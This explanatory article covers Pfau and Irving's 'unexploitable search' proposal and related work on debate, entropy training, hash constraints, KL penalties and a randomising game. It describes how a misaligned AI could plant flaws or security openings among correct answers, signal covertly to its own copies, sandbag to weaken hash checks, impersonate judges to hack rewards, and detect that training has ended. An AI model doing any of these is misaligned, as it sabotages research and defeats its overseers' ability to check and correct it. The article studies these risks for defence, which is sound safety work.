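# Unexploitable search: Pfau and Irving's proposal for AI tasks with many correct answers

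## How correct answers can still serve a hidden aim

Unexploitable search is a proposed safety property for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do open-ended work such as programming or research, which rarely has one right answer. Thousands of different programs could meet the same request, differing in anything from variable names to overall design. The features that a request leaves open are called its free parameters. A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims that its developers did not intend, could always choose these features to serve its own aims without ever giving a wrong answer. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, called this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*, a May 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They proposed a training game meant to make the search for answers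 unexploitable, so that the AI has no free parameters it can use for its own aims.

The problem grew out of work on scalable oversight, which studies how to give an AI accurate feedback in training when the people judging it lack the time or skill to check what it does. Irving and two co-authors proposed debate as a solution in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human (or a model of one) judges, and training rewards the winner. To save effort, the debaters usually narrow the argument to one disputed sub-point after another, and the judge rules only on the last. The hope is that a single path through the argument is good evidence about the whole, much as one game of Go is about which player is stronger.

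About two weeks before the post, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) had worked out what debate might achieve in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a research agent inside an AI company that works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours on a question that would take a person a week or two. The agent sends out something like a research paper, and the staff then reset the datacentre. The safety case addresses the danger that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking data or putting bugs in code.

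Buhl and colleagues' argument has four steps. First, training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its own strategy. Second, near that equilibrium, at most a small fraction ε′ of answers are wrong. Third, retraining during deployment keeps the error rate from rising much above ε′. Fourth, the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. They do not think anyone can make this argument strongly with current techniques, partly because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward behaviour during training so that training never reinforces it.

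### What the error bound covers

The last step needs a low-stakes setting, one in which a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The idea comes from Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021). If no handful of decisions matters much, overseers can care about average behaviour and correct faults by retraining as they appear. Buhl and colleagues put the resulting guarantee as a bound on regret, the value lost compared with an aligned system making the same decisions:

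regret = O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here T is the number of decisions, and ρ is the most that any single decision can change the total value, assuming aligned behaviour afterwards. The latency k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes account of new data, so ρk is roughly the damage a fault can do before it is repaired. The O means "up to a constant factor".

The term ρk√T accounts for mistakes made during learning. It grows more slowly than T, so its average per decision shrinks towards zero. Christiano took it from the theory of online learning, where the proof requires a convex loss function (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the global minimum). Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but he expects a similar bound for them on heuristic grounds. The term ρε′T accounts for the judge's imperfection, with ε′T wrong answers each adding at most ρ.

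As an invented example, suppose ρ is 1 unit, k is 10 and ε′ is 1%, ignoring constants. After 10,000 decisions, the loss from learning is 1,000 units and the loss from wrong answers is 100. After a million decisions, each is 10,000. Beyond that point the loss from wrong answers is larger, and it keeps growing by about 0.01 units per decision for as long as the system runs.

Buhl and colleagues conservatively treat each of those wrong answers as if it did the worst possible damage, and argue that effective sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. But they don't count any harm from correct answers. Christiano's original version avoids this problem because it assumes a perfect objective that scores each decision by its full expected consequences. Debate replaces that objective with a verdict on whether an answer is correct, which leaves out any harm that a correct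 answer does. Christiano warned that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

In a footnote to their safety case, Buhl and colleagues concede that a paper might contain true but subtly misleading claims, which debate over questions like "are there untrue claims in this paper?" might miss. Debating each step of the agent's work helps somewhat. For "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors", they think other methods may be necessary, and they say they were working on one, unexploitable search. Resetting the datacentre makes coordination harder but doesn't rule it out. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument could fail because two runs of the same model can be biased in the same direction without exchanging a message.

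### The problem stated formally

Pfau and Irving start with a set X of possible requests, a set Y of possible answers, and a visible reward R: X × Y → [0,1], which the overseer can compute and uses for training. An agent A turns a request x into an answer A(x). Finding the best answer to every request is usually infeasible, so they use A*, an agent whose average reward over the incoming requests is near-optimal, as the standard for comparison. Any remedy has to keep the average reward within a small amount ε of A*'s. Without that condition, an AI could trivially solve the problem by answering every request with a blank page, which would leave nothing to exploit.

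Within that tolerance, the task is to design a game whose approximate equilibria block either the pursuit of a hidden objective or covert signalling. The hidden objective S is a second reward, unknown to the overseer, that the AI aims to maximise. In covert signalling, the AI holds some bits z unrelated to the request and chooses its answer so that whoever sees the answer can work out z. The measure of success for signalling is Shannon's channel capacity, the most information that the choice of answer can carry.

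Suppose that eight programs pass every test the overseer runs, so each earns R = 1 and the overseer cannot tell them apart. Four are sound, and the other four have one flaw each. One of those flaws serves S by leaving an opening through which the AI could later reach the company's servers.

An AI that wants to signal can agree on a numbering of the eight programs with a recipient, perhaps another copy of itself. Each choice then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so ten such requests carry 30 bits, enough to pick out one message from about a billion. An AI that wants S can do something even simpler and deliver the program with the useful opening every time. Both policies earn full marks. An AI that chose uniformly at random would send no message, and would deliver the S-serving program one time in eight (and a flawed program of some kind half the time).

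Pfau and Irving care mostly about S, but the signalling version has the advantage that it can be defined without S, about which the overseer knows nothing. They call the version about S "roughly" a corollary of the signalling version, because an AI that cannot use its answers as a high-capacity channel will have difficulty optimising anything else.

The word "roughly" matters here because an AI can serve S without sending any information. The AI that always delivers the same flawed program serves S perfectly, but its output never changes, so its channel capacity is zero. An AI could also signal 2 bits per request by choosing among the four sound programs, without serving S at all.

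The remark holds up better when the hidden aim can vary. Suppose the AI learns only after training which of the eight programs serves its aim, for instance from a document it reads on the job. To serve that aim, it must let its answer depend on what it has learned, and a closed channel prevents this. If each of the eight programs is equally likely to be the one that serves the aim, the AI will choose it one time in eight on average. But if training has already fixed the aim in the model's weights, the AI can serve it without learning anything further. Closing the channel is not enough against that kind of aim, and a remedy has to spread the AI's choices over many answers. Pfau and Irving build their game around S and set the signalling version aside.

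### Is it just sandbagging?

In Pfau and Irving's example, researchers ask an AI for advice on which experiments to run first. The AI gives sound advice but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked.

A commenter on the post objected that leaving out the overlooked problem is ordinary sandbagging, meaning deliberately scoring below one's ability. If judges compare advice that mentions the problem with advice that doesn't, they will prefer the first as long as they can recognise the problem. Developers can build such pairwise comparisons into the reward, so an AI that withholds the problem gives up reward. For the commenter, the central case is an answer that does as well as possible on everything the overseers can check and also very subtly does something else, such as adding a security vulnerability, persuading the reader of something unrelated, or biasing an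 experiment towards the wrong conclusion.

The commenter added that even some of those cases reduce to a familiar problem once there is a critic. If a human would recognise the flaw when someone pointed it out, debate can reward a critic for doing so, and the remaining problem is making sure the critic really tries. This requires rewarding the critic more for exposing real flaws than for inventing fake ones. Some flaws, however, may be too subtle for a human to recognise even with the best possible explanation.

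The reply, evidently from Pfau or Irving since it refers to "our classifiers", gave two ways research sabotage can differ from the usual sandbagging. In the first, a model easily finds a harmful answer, but nobody can easily find an argument against it that a human would follow. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Randomisation might still help, because it can push the AI to spread its choices without anyone having to explain what is wrong with a particular one. In the second, the AI prepares for a catastrophic action over many steps. Overseers may be able to spot any single catastrophic action and still miss the preparation, for instance because whoever checks one step cannot see or take in all the earlier ones.

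The reply classifies this second case as high stakes, which seems odd because the post defines the problem on low-stakes tasks. The regret bound suggests how both labels can fit. Each planted opening does little harm if the AI behaves well from then on, so planting it looks like a low-stakes decision. The later decision to use the openings causes the loss, and by then it may be worth far more than the ρ assumed at the start.

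The commenter has the stronger argument about the example. If mentioning the overlooked problem raises R, then leaving it out lowers the score, and the case falls outside the formal problem. The case falls within it only if R is coarse enough to score the advice on soundness alone. Whether a case counts as sandbagging or exploitable search therefore depends on the quality of the reward. Suppose a critic could convince a judge that three of the four flawed programs are flawed, but not the one that serves S. Five of the eight programs would still earn full marks. An AI choosing among those five at random would deliver a flawed program one time in five, down from one in two, but it would deliver the program that serves S more often, one time in five instead of one in eight.

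### Debate training in 2026

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested how far debate can sharpen a reward in practice in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and the true answers only for evaluation. When the judge worked alone, the model learned to fool it, so reward rose while accuracy fell. Well before the end of training, nearly every solution contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. When the same model also trained as a critic attacking the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic, and then held up. Training directly on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

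The critics needed a word limit because, in early runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The team tested limits of up to 150 words. Parallel work by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also found rising accuracy, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Pfau studied a substitute for training that needs less compute, in which the critic writes several critiques and the most damaging one counts. Most of the benefit came from averaging over more critiques, and selecting the most damaging one added little except in one coding test that also allowed rebuttals.

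These results concern wrong answers on problems where a wrong answer is easy to identify afterwards. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested the method on tasks without checkable answers, which have the most free parameters. Even in their mathematics problems, the judge rules only on the final answer and does not constrain the steps leading to it.

The theory has moved faster. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the opponent either contests one or shows that the whole argument depends on too few of them. Suppose a claim holds if most published papers support it, and the debater alleges that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the debater has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who checks one of the alleged supporters at random has at least a one in four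 chance of catching a lie, and repeating the check raises the odds. Honesty is then the best strategy for each side on every question, whatever the other side does, whereas the earlier protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind guaranteed honesty only on average. The new protocol handles the same class of problems, those that break down into sub-claims without becoming too sensitive to small errors, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box. But the protocol only settles whether a given claim is true. Since "this program passes every test" is true of all eight programs, the AI can still choose which one to hand over.

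## Older ways to control the choice among good answers

One way to take that choice away is to reward the AI for varying its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever earns reward, gives an AI no reason to vary them. Maximum-entropy training adds a bonus for entropy, a measure in bits of how widely a random choice spreads over its options. For a single request, the AI then maximises

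E[R(y)] + λH(π)

Here π is the AI's probability distribution over answers y, H(π) is its entropy, and λ sets the size of the bonus. At the optimum, the AI picks answers with equal rewards equally often, and answers with higher rewards more often.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, have a similar aim. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes them as a way to propose varied candidates by sampling each roughly in proportion to its reward. The model builds an answer piece by piece, and training assigns each possible step a number called its flow. The total flow into an unfinished answer must equal the total flow out of it, and the total flow into a finished answer must equal its reward. A model that picks its steps in proportion to these flows produces finished answers in proportion to their rewards. For example, three answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 get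 probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The average reward in that example is only 0.9, which may be too low for the tolerance ε. Designers can sharpen the distribution by training on a power of the reward. If they used the tenth power, the third answer would appear about once in 2,000 tries.

If training reached the optimum, the reward alone would determine every probability, and S would have no effect. Pfau and Irving accept this in *Unexploitable search*, but they expect that finding the optimum is intractable in most cases. If so, the optimum's properties are a poor guide to the model that training actually produces.

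Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, have since proved a bound for models that fall short of the optimum. The gap between the model's distribution and the ideal one is at most proportional to √(CL), where L is the average training loss and C is a coverage ratio. C is large when training rarely samples the places where the flows are wrong. If training never samples some of those places, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This seriously limits the bound's use for programs of several hundred lines, because training can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

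### Variety of the wrong kind

Below its maximum, entropy can also rise without improving safety. Suppose each of the eight programs has ten variable names, with 16 options for each name. Choosing the names at random adds 10 × log₂ 16 = 40 bits of entropy, while choosing the program at random adds only 3. An AI that always delivers the program serving S but chooses the names at random therefore produces 40 of the 43 possible bits, while an honest AI that chooses the program at random but keeps the names fixed produces only 3.

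Even the exact optimum depends on what counts as one answer. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) showed that GFlowNet training is a form of maximum-entropy training with a corrected reward. The correction is needed because plain maximum-entropy training favours objects that the model can build in many ways. A language model writing from left to right can build each text in only one way, but many texts can express the same program. If the program serving S has eight times as many wordings as each of the other seven, then even without any steering by the AI, a uniform choice over texts picks that program 8 times in 15.

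### Training tends to narrow the choice

Entropy bonuses also work against training's general tendency to reduce entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found this tendency in many policy-gradient algorithms, the standard methods for training language models on rewards. When the successful answers are already likely, reinforcing them concentrates more probability on them. Even rounding the model's outputs to 16 bits can reduce entropy, because it distorts the limits that these algorithms place on each update.

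Equal rewards don't prevent the narrowing. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, traced it to the way training weights each answer's update by how often the model already gives that answer. In their simplified model, the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Say two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest of the time the model is wrong. The average reward is 0.5, so both answers beat it by 0.5, but the first gets an update of 0.15 and the second only 0.10. The more common answer pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, which seems too strong when rewards are equal. By their own formula, the drift stops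 once every answer is correct, because no answer then beats the average.

In practice the narrowing is severe. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), built a benchmark that automatically checks whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses, so that a reworded answer doesn't count as a new one. Before training, a small Qwen model solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After one kind of training, that fell to as few as 22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but two answers to the same problem were the same colouring 95% of the time.

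An overseer who sees the same program every time can't infer a hidden aim from that, since ordinary models behave that way too.

Both teams offer remedies. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its current frequency, so that training reinforces rare answers more strongly. In theory, once a model samples answers in proportion to their original reward, further training leaves that distribution unchanged. The method cut the distance from the ideal distribution by almost 90% on a two-dimensional test grid, but by about 30% in four dimensions. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of every correct solution found so far and keep training the model on all of them equally. Their small models became more accurate and more varied, but the method can only preserve solutions that the model has already produced, and a misaligned model could avoid ever producing the sound programs.

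Both remedies also need a rule for deciding when two answers are really different. A checker can supply one for graph colourings, but nobody has one for a research plan or a large codebase. Without such a rule, the model can get credit for variety by changing variable names.

### Hash constraints

An overseer could shrink the set of acceptable answers until the AI has almost no choice, instead of rewarding variety. Theoretical computer scientists use random hash functions for this. A hash function turns any text into a string of k bits that looks random, and the overseer accepts only answers whose hash is all zeros. Each answer passes with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so if there are N good answers, about N/2ᵏ survive. The overseer raises k until the reward drops, which happens near k = log₂ N and so gives an estimate of N. The overseer has to repeat this for each request.

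With the eight programs, a 1-bit hash leaves four on average, a 2-bit hash leaves two and a 3-bit hash leaves one, so at 3 bits the hash determines the choice instead of the AI. The program serving S survives a 3-bit hash one time in eight, so even an AI that delivers it whenever possible will deliver it no more often than random choice would.

Pfau and Irving reject the method because no efficient algorithm can carry it out when k is large. The only general way to find a text with a given hash is to try texts until one matches, which takes about 2ᵏ attempts. When k is 3, that means about eight attempts, but a long program whose whitespace, comments and variable names can all vary may need a k of 1,000 or more, which would take at least about 10³⁰¹ attempts.

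Stopping at a smaller k doesn't help much either. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for the institute's Alignment Project, points out that a model can reword its preferred solution until the text passes. In the version with 40 bits of variable names, passing a 20-bit hash takes about a million attempts, and roughly a million namings of the program serving S will pass. The overseer would have to hash the design rather than the text, which again requires a rule for telling designs apart.

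Sandbagging is another difficulty, and UK AISI also lists it as an open problem. The overseer decides how far to raise k by watching the model's reward, and the model can fail on purpose. If it pretends to find no good program at 2 bits, the overseer settles for 1 bit, thinking there were only a couple of good programs. The program serving S then survives half the time instead of one time in eight.

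### Staying close to what a person would write

In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a rival method that uses what people know about safe behaviour. A person takes over from the AI at any point partway through its work and continues as effectively and safely as they can. Training then penalises the AI according to how far the probabilities for its own continuation depart from those for the person's, as measured by KL divergence. People can't do this at every step of training, so a second AI learns to imitate their continuations and supplies the probabilities for the comparison.

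Let π₀ be the reference probabilities and β the strength of the penalty. The AI maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer, which rearranges to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference gives every answer the same probability. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential terms cancel, so their relative odds are the same as under the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for any β.

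Suppose people would write each of the four sound programs 24% of the time and each of the flawed ones 1% of the time. At the optimum, the AI delivers the program serving S one time in 100, far less often than the one time in eight under a uniform choice. GX-Chen and colleagues see the inherited odds as a defect, because good but unusual answers stay rare, and they adjust the reward to make all high-scoring answers equally likely. That would reduce safety here, because the AI would deliver the program serving S one time in eight.

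The result depends on the rewards being equal. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a commonly used β of 0.001, an advantage of 0.1 in reward makes an answer 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as another that has the same probability under the reference model. If a flaw made a program score even slightly better, human reluctance to write it would have almost no effect on how likely the trained model was to produce it.

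This method also has trouble reaching the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with very simple language models in which KL-penalised training drove the share of valid answers towards 1 and entropy towards 0. This happened with all eight random starting models, even though the same type of model could have come much closer to the target distribution. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved variety well in Python and meal planning, where the original model was already varied, but lowered accuracy on average across three kinds of task.

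The penalty works best against sabotage that no person would produce by accident. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas that he linked to, gives the example of complex actions to fool humans combined with an advanced attack on an AI monitor. The penalty works less well against ordinary bugs. An AI that always delivers a program people write 1% of the time incurs a penalty of β log 100, or about 0.046 if β is 0.01, and it might accept that penalty in pursuit of S if training stops short of the optimum.

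### Can anyone supply a trustworthy reference?

The reference must itself be safe, and imitation alone doesn't guarantee this. A scheming AI, one that hides its aims until it can act on them, might imitate people faithfully on human-written text. But while writing its own text, it could notice a mistake no person would make, conclude that it is no longer in training, and misbehave. The write-up proposes having people continue AI-written text in chunks of around 200 words, so that the AI can no longer take an AI-written opening as a sign that training is over. The technique is close to DAgger, an established method for imitation learning. But text from a model trained on rewards looks less human, so the chunks may have to be much shorter, which makes the human labour more expensive.

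Pfau first read Greenblatt's proposal as an ordinary penalty over actions, with the same weakness as an entropy bonus, but withdrew that objection after looking at the write-up. He also objected that the method needs people available throughout training and runs into a bottleneck once AI passes human ability. He has in mind AI research done by systems at the level of artificial general intelligence, where he doesn't want to assume that human labour is cheap or that people are capable enough to continue the work. If such people were cheaply available, he said, he could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method. He would still want to know how many demonstrations it needs and how long it takes to train away a bad start, such as a model whose first working solution imports an insecure package.

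The human ceiling isn't absolute, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. An answer that people would give one time in a million incurs a penalty of about 14β, so the AI can still gain by giving it if β is below about 0.07 and the answer raises the reward from 0 to 1. But the penalty is the same whether the rare answer is brilliant or malicious.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, raise a deeper problem with learned references. Suppose people would never run a certain dangerous command, but an imitator trained on too few examples gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An AI that runs the command one time in 1,000 matches the imitator exactly and receives no penalty, though its KL divergence from people's actual behavior is infinite.

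They then prove a more general result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and favours simple ones. In a new situation, this imitator assigns some probability to people starting to behave in simple but unprecedented ways, such as maximising reward. An agent can therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then switch to pursuing near-maximal reward. Its total KL divergence from the imitator doesn't grow with how long it does this. More training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty towards Mixtral, a strong predictive model at the time, the trained model did exploit the probability that Mixtral assigned to simple behaviour. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

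The theorem is about agents that exploit a flawed reward, whereas in exploitable search the reward can be the same for every answer. It still weakens Greenblatt's proposal, because the AI inherits the imitator's probabilities rather than the human ones, including any excess probability on flawed programs. Having people continue the AI's own text should make unfamiliar situations rarer, but it can't eliminate them. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which has better guarantees in theory. However, an exact version is intractable, and the requests for help would further increase the need for people on call.

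### Short-sighted reward

Pfau and Irving also note an overlap with multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI learns a series of harmless-looking steps that together earn reward in a way nobody intended. In ordinary training, a later reward can reinforce the earlier steps that led to it. Google DeepMind's MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) addresses this by giving each step only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future.

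Suppose one of the eight programs contains an opening that the AI could use next week to tamper with its own scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning across both weeks would make the AI more likely to plant such openings. MONA would not, because next week's scores have no effect on this week's update. If MONA worked perfectly, training would never teach the AI a long plan whose individual steps the overseer had no reason to approve. But the AI also can't learn good long-term strategies unless the overseer can see their value in advance.

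But MONA removes only one source of hidden aims. If the AI already has S for some other reason, all eight programs still earn the same reward and approval this week, so it can keep delivering the one it prefers. Randomising the choice would limit the effect of that preference wherever it came from, but would not stop training from creating new preferences.

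## A game that rewards unpredictable choice

Pfau and Irving propose to make the AI randomise by giving it an opponent that can take advantage of predictable choices. *Unexploitable search* credits the idea of controlling entropy through a game to David "Davidad" Dalrymple, founding director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK research funder ARIA. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that would keep an AI system within a safety specification by checking mathematical proofs about its behaviour. Many plans can meet the same specification, so an AI behind a gatekeeper could still have free parameters to exploit.

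Pfau and Irving ultimately want to limit the probability that an answer scores highly on S. They start with an easier target, the weak goal, under which the AI gives bad answers at most half the time. Even this is impossible for some tasks. For example, if every program that passes the tests has a flaw, the AI has to deliver a flawed program or give up visible reward.

To exclude such tasks, they make the symmetric solutions assumption, which is that every bad answer has a good one near it with similar visible reward. This would be true if every bad program were a good program with a few subtle flaws that someone could remove without lowering the visible reward much. They don't define "near", but say that a finer analysis of players with limited computing power would need to define it.

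### The rules

The game has two players, Alice and Bob, and one of them wins each round. For each request:

1. Bob chooses a classifier E, which labels every possible answer either evil or not evil, and doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice writes an answer.
3. If E does not label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If E labels it evil, Bob has to produce an answer that scores about as well and that E does not label evil. He wins if he can, and Alice wins if he can't.

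Bob can label any answer "evil", whether or not it is harmful, and nobody has to know what S is. The answers he leaves unlabelled form the accepted set.

Without the fourth step, Bob could label everything evil and win every round. His own answer must also score well. If it only had to be an answer he accepts, he could accept only a blank page, and Alice could win only by handing in blank pages.

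Alice must also answer without seeing E, or she would pick an accepted answer and always win. Bob must choose E before he sees her answer, or he would label that answer evil. Each player therefore does better by predicting the other and by being hard to predict. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices and chooses paper.

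### Eight programs, one accepted

The eight programs are numbered 1 to 8. Programs 1 to 4 are sound, and program 8 serves S. Bob does best by accepting exactly one program. Accepting a second would only give Alice another way to win, and accepting none would leave him with nothing to hand over. Alice therefore wins only if she delivers the one program that Bob secretly accepted.

Over many rounds, Bob can learn how often Alice delivers each program and accept the one she delivers least. Her win rate then depends on how she chooses:

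| How Alice chooses | A best choice for Bob to accept | Alice's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always program 8 | Program 1 | 0 |
| Evenly among the four sound programs | Program 5 | 0 |
| Program 8 half the time, otherwise evenly among the rest | Program 1 | 1/14 |
| Evenly among all eight | Any one program | 1/8 |

Alice loses every round if she always serves S, so training pushes her away from doing that. She also loses every round if she delivers only sound programs, because Bob can accept a flawed program that she never delivers. The rules reward her only for being unpredictable, and whether that makes her safer depends on how many of the high-scoring answers are good.

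### Why Alice chooses uniformly

Suppose n answers earn R = 1 and all others earn 0, and let pᵢ be the probability that Alice gives good answer i. If Bob accepts only answer i, she wins with probability pᵢ. He can accept only the good answer she gives least often, so she can't guarantee a better win rate than the smallest pᵢ. The n probabilities add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/n, and it reaches 1/n only when they are all equal. Her best strategy is therefore to choose uniformly among the n good answers.

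Let qᵢ be the probability that Bob accepts good answer i. Alice can give the answer he accepts most often, so to hold her to 1/n he must keep every qᵢ at or below 1/n. The qᵢ then add up to at most 1, so he accepts at most one good answer on average. He must also accept at least one every time, because otherwise Alice would win outright with any good answer. He therefore accepts exactly one each time, chosen uniformly at random.

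These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the kind that debate training aims for. Pfau and Irving call it unique, but only Alice's strategy is. Bob can also sometimes accept worthless answers, provided he accepts each one at most 1/n of the time.

Their notation doesn't quite match their argument. In the post, Bob draws E from functions that each pick out a single good answer. E is the classifier for evil, so read literally, Bob labels one good answer evil and accepts the rest. In the running example, Alice would then win seven times in eight by choosing uniformly, and Bob could cut that to one in eight by accepting only one program. Their proof sketch adds up the probabilities that Bob accepts each answer, which works only if the single answer is the one he accepts.

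"Similar scoring" in the fourth step also has to mean that Bob's answer scores at least as high as Alice's, perhaps with some small shortfall δ allowed. Suppose Bob accepts one good program and Alice hands in a blank page. His program scores 1 and hers scores 0. Those scores aren't similar, so Alice would win if the phrase were read literally.

The size of δ matters when scores aren't equal. If δ is zero and program 8 beats the other seven by a thousandth of a point, Bob can't respond to it with any of them, so Alice can deliver it every time and win. If δ is positive, then by the same proof Alice chooses uniformly among all answers within δ of the top score. A larger δ gives more protection against small differences in score, and Alice gives up at most δ of visible reward on any answer.

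Pfau and Irving's problem is to find a game whose approximate equilibria are safe, which is harder. Suppose training brings Alice's guaranteed win rate to within one percentage point of the best possible. With eight programs, the best is 12.5%, so she must deliver each program at least 11.5% of the time. That leaves at most 19.5% for program 8, which is still a useful limit. With 1,000 equally good programs, the best possible rate is only 0.1%. If Alice always serves S, her guaranteed win rate is zero, but that is still within one percentage point of the best, because she loses less by being predictable when a task has more good answers.

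### What uniform choice prevents

Suppose an AI answers ten requests, each with its own set of eight programs like the ones above. A misaligned AI that chooses freely can serve S every time. If it chooses uniformly and independently, the chance that it serves S all ten times is (1/8)¹⁰, or about one in a billion.

How much this helps depends on how many openings S requires. The AI has about a 0.4% chance of getting openings in at least five of the ten programs, but a 74% chance of getting at least one. The developers should still expect five of the ten programs to be flawed, with only about one chance in a thousand that all ten are sound.

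In the comments on the post, Pfau said one possible aim was to make it hard for Alice to pick vulnerabilities that all serve the same side objective. UK AISI later said more generally that a method should force a model to randomise over every adversarial side objective it can access. Choosing uniformly among the good answers does this for any S, because Alice's average score on S is then the plain average over those answers, whether or not she knows S.

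The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that the ten choices are independent, which the rules don't guarantee. Alice could draw one number from 1 to 8 and deliver that program for all ten requests. Her choice on each request would still be uniform, and she would win her full share of rounds. But one time in eight she would draw program 8 and deliver S for all ten. Bob could prevent this only if he saw her earlier answers, because he could predict the rest from the first one. If Alice took her number from something in the requests, such as the date, Bob could learn that pattern too, since he sees each request before he chooses E.

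### Are at least half of the answers good?

Pfau and Irving say that, under the symmetric solutions assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are good if she chooses uniformly at random. They don't spell out this step, and the check that follows is not theirs.

The step is valid if each bad answer has a good neighbour of its own, which means there are at least as many good answers as bad ones. In the running example, each of the four flawed programs can have a different sound program as its neighbour.

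But the assumption as stated allows many bad answers to be close to the same good one. Suppose three independent flaws could be added to a sound program, in any combination, without the tests detecting them. There are then seven flawed versions and one sound one, all with the same score. Removing the flaws from any flawed version gives the sound one, so the symmetric solutions assumption appears to be satisfied. Yet an Alice who chooses uniformly among the eight delivers the sound program only one time in eight.

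Alice also serves S more often in this version. If one of the three flaws serves S, four of the eight programs contain it, so Alice serves S half the time. The chance that ten out of ten programs serve S is then about one in a thousand instead of one in a billion.

If each good answer is the chosen neighbour of at most d bad ones, the good share is at least 1/(1+d). The weak goal follows when d is 1. With ten independent flaws, d is 1,023, so the guaranteed good share is only 1/1,024.

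Pfau expects more than half of the answers to be good. In the comments, he wrote that ideal sampling in proportion to reward would intuitively give good answers almost all the time, and that highlighting the symmetric solutions assumption had obscured this. He may be right if there are far more harmless ways to vary a program than harmful ones. If a program has 100 places where the author has a free choice, and one option in ten at each place is a flaw that the tests miss, only about one passing program in 38,000 is sound. If one option in 10,000 is a flaw, about 99% are sound. The symmetric solutions assumption is compatible with both cases, so estimating the proportion of good answers requires evidence about the task.

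### The maximum-entropy optimum again

Researchers had connected entropy with games well before this proposal. A 2004 result by Grünwald and Dawid concerns a guessing game in which an opponent announces a probability q(y) for each answer. The player who gives answer y receives −log q(y), which is larger when the opponent thought that answer less likely. The opponent's best announcement is the player's true distribution, and the player's average payoff is then the entropy of that distribution, so the player does best by maximising entropy. Eysenbach and Levine extended the result to tasks with rewards, where maximum-entropy training is equivalent to preparing for an opponent who can alter the reward in a particular way.

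Pfau and Irving's game has a different payoff, which matters when Alice falls short of the optimum. If she never delivers program 1 but chooses evenly among the other seven, her choices have 2.8 of the 3 possible bits of entropy, so an entropy bonus would barely penalise her. But in the game, she loses every round to a Bob who accepts only program 1.

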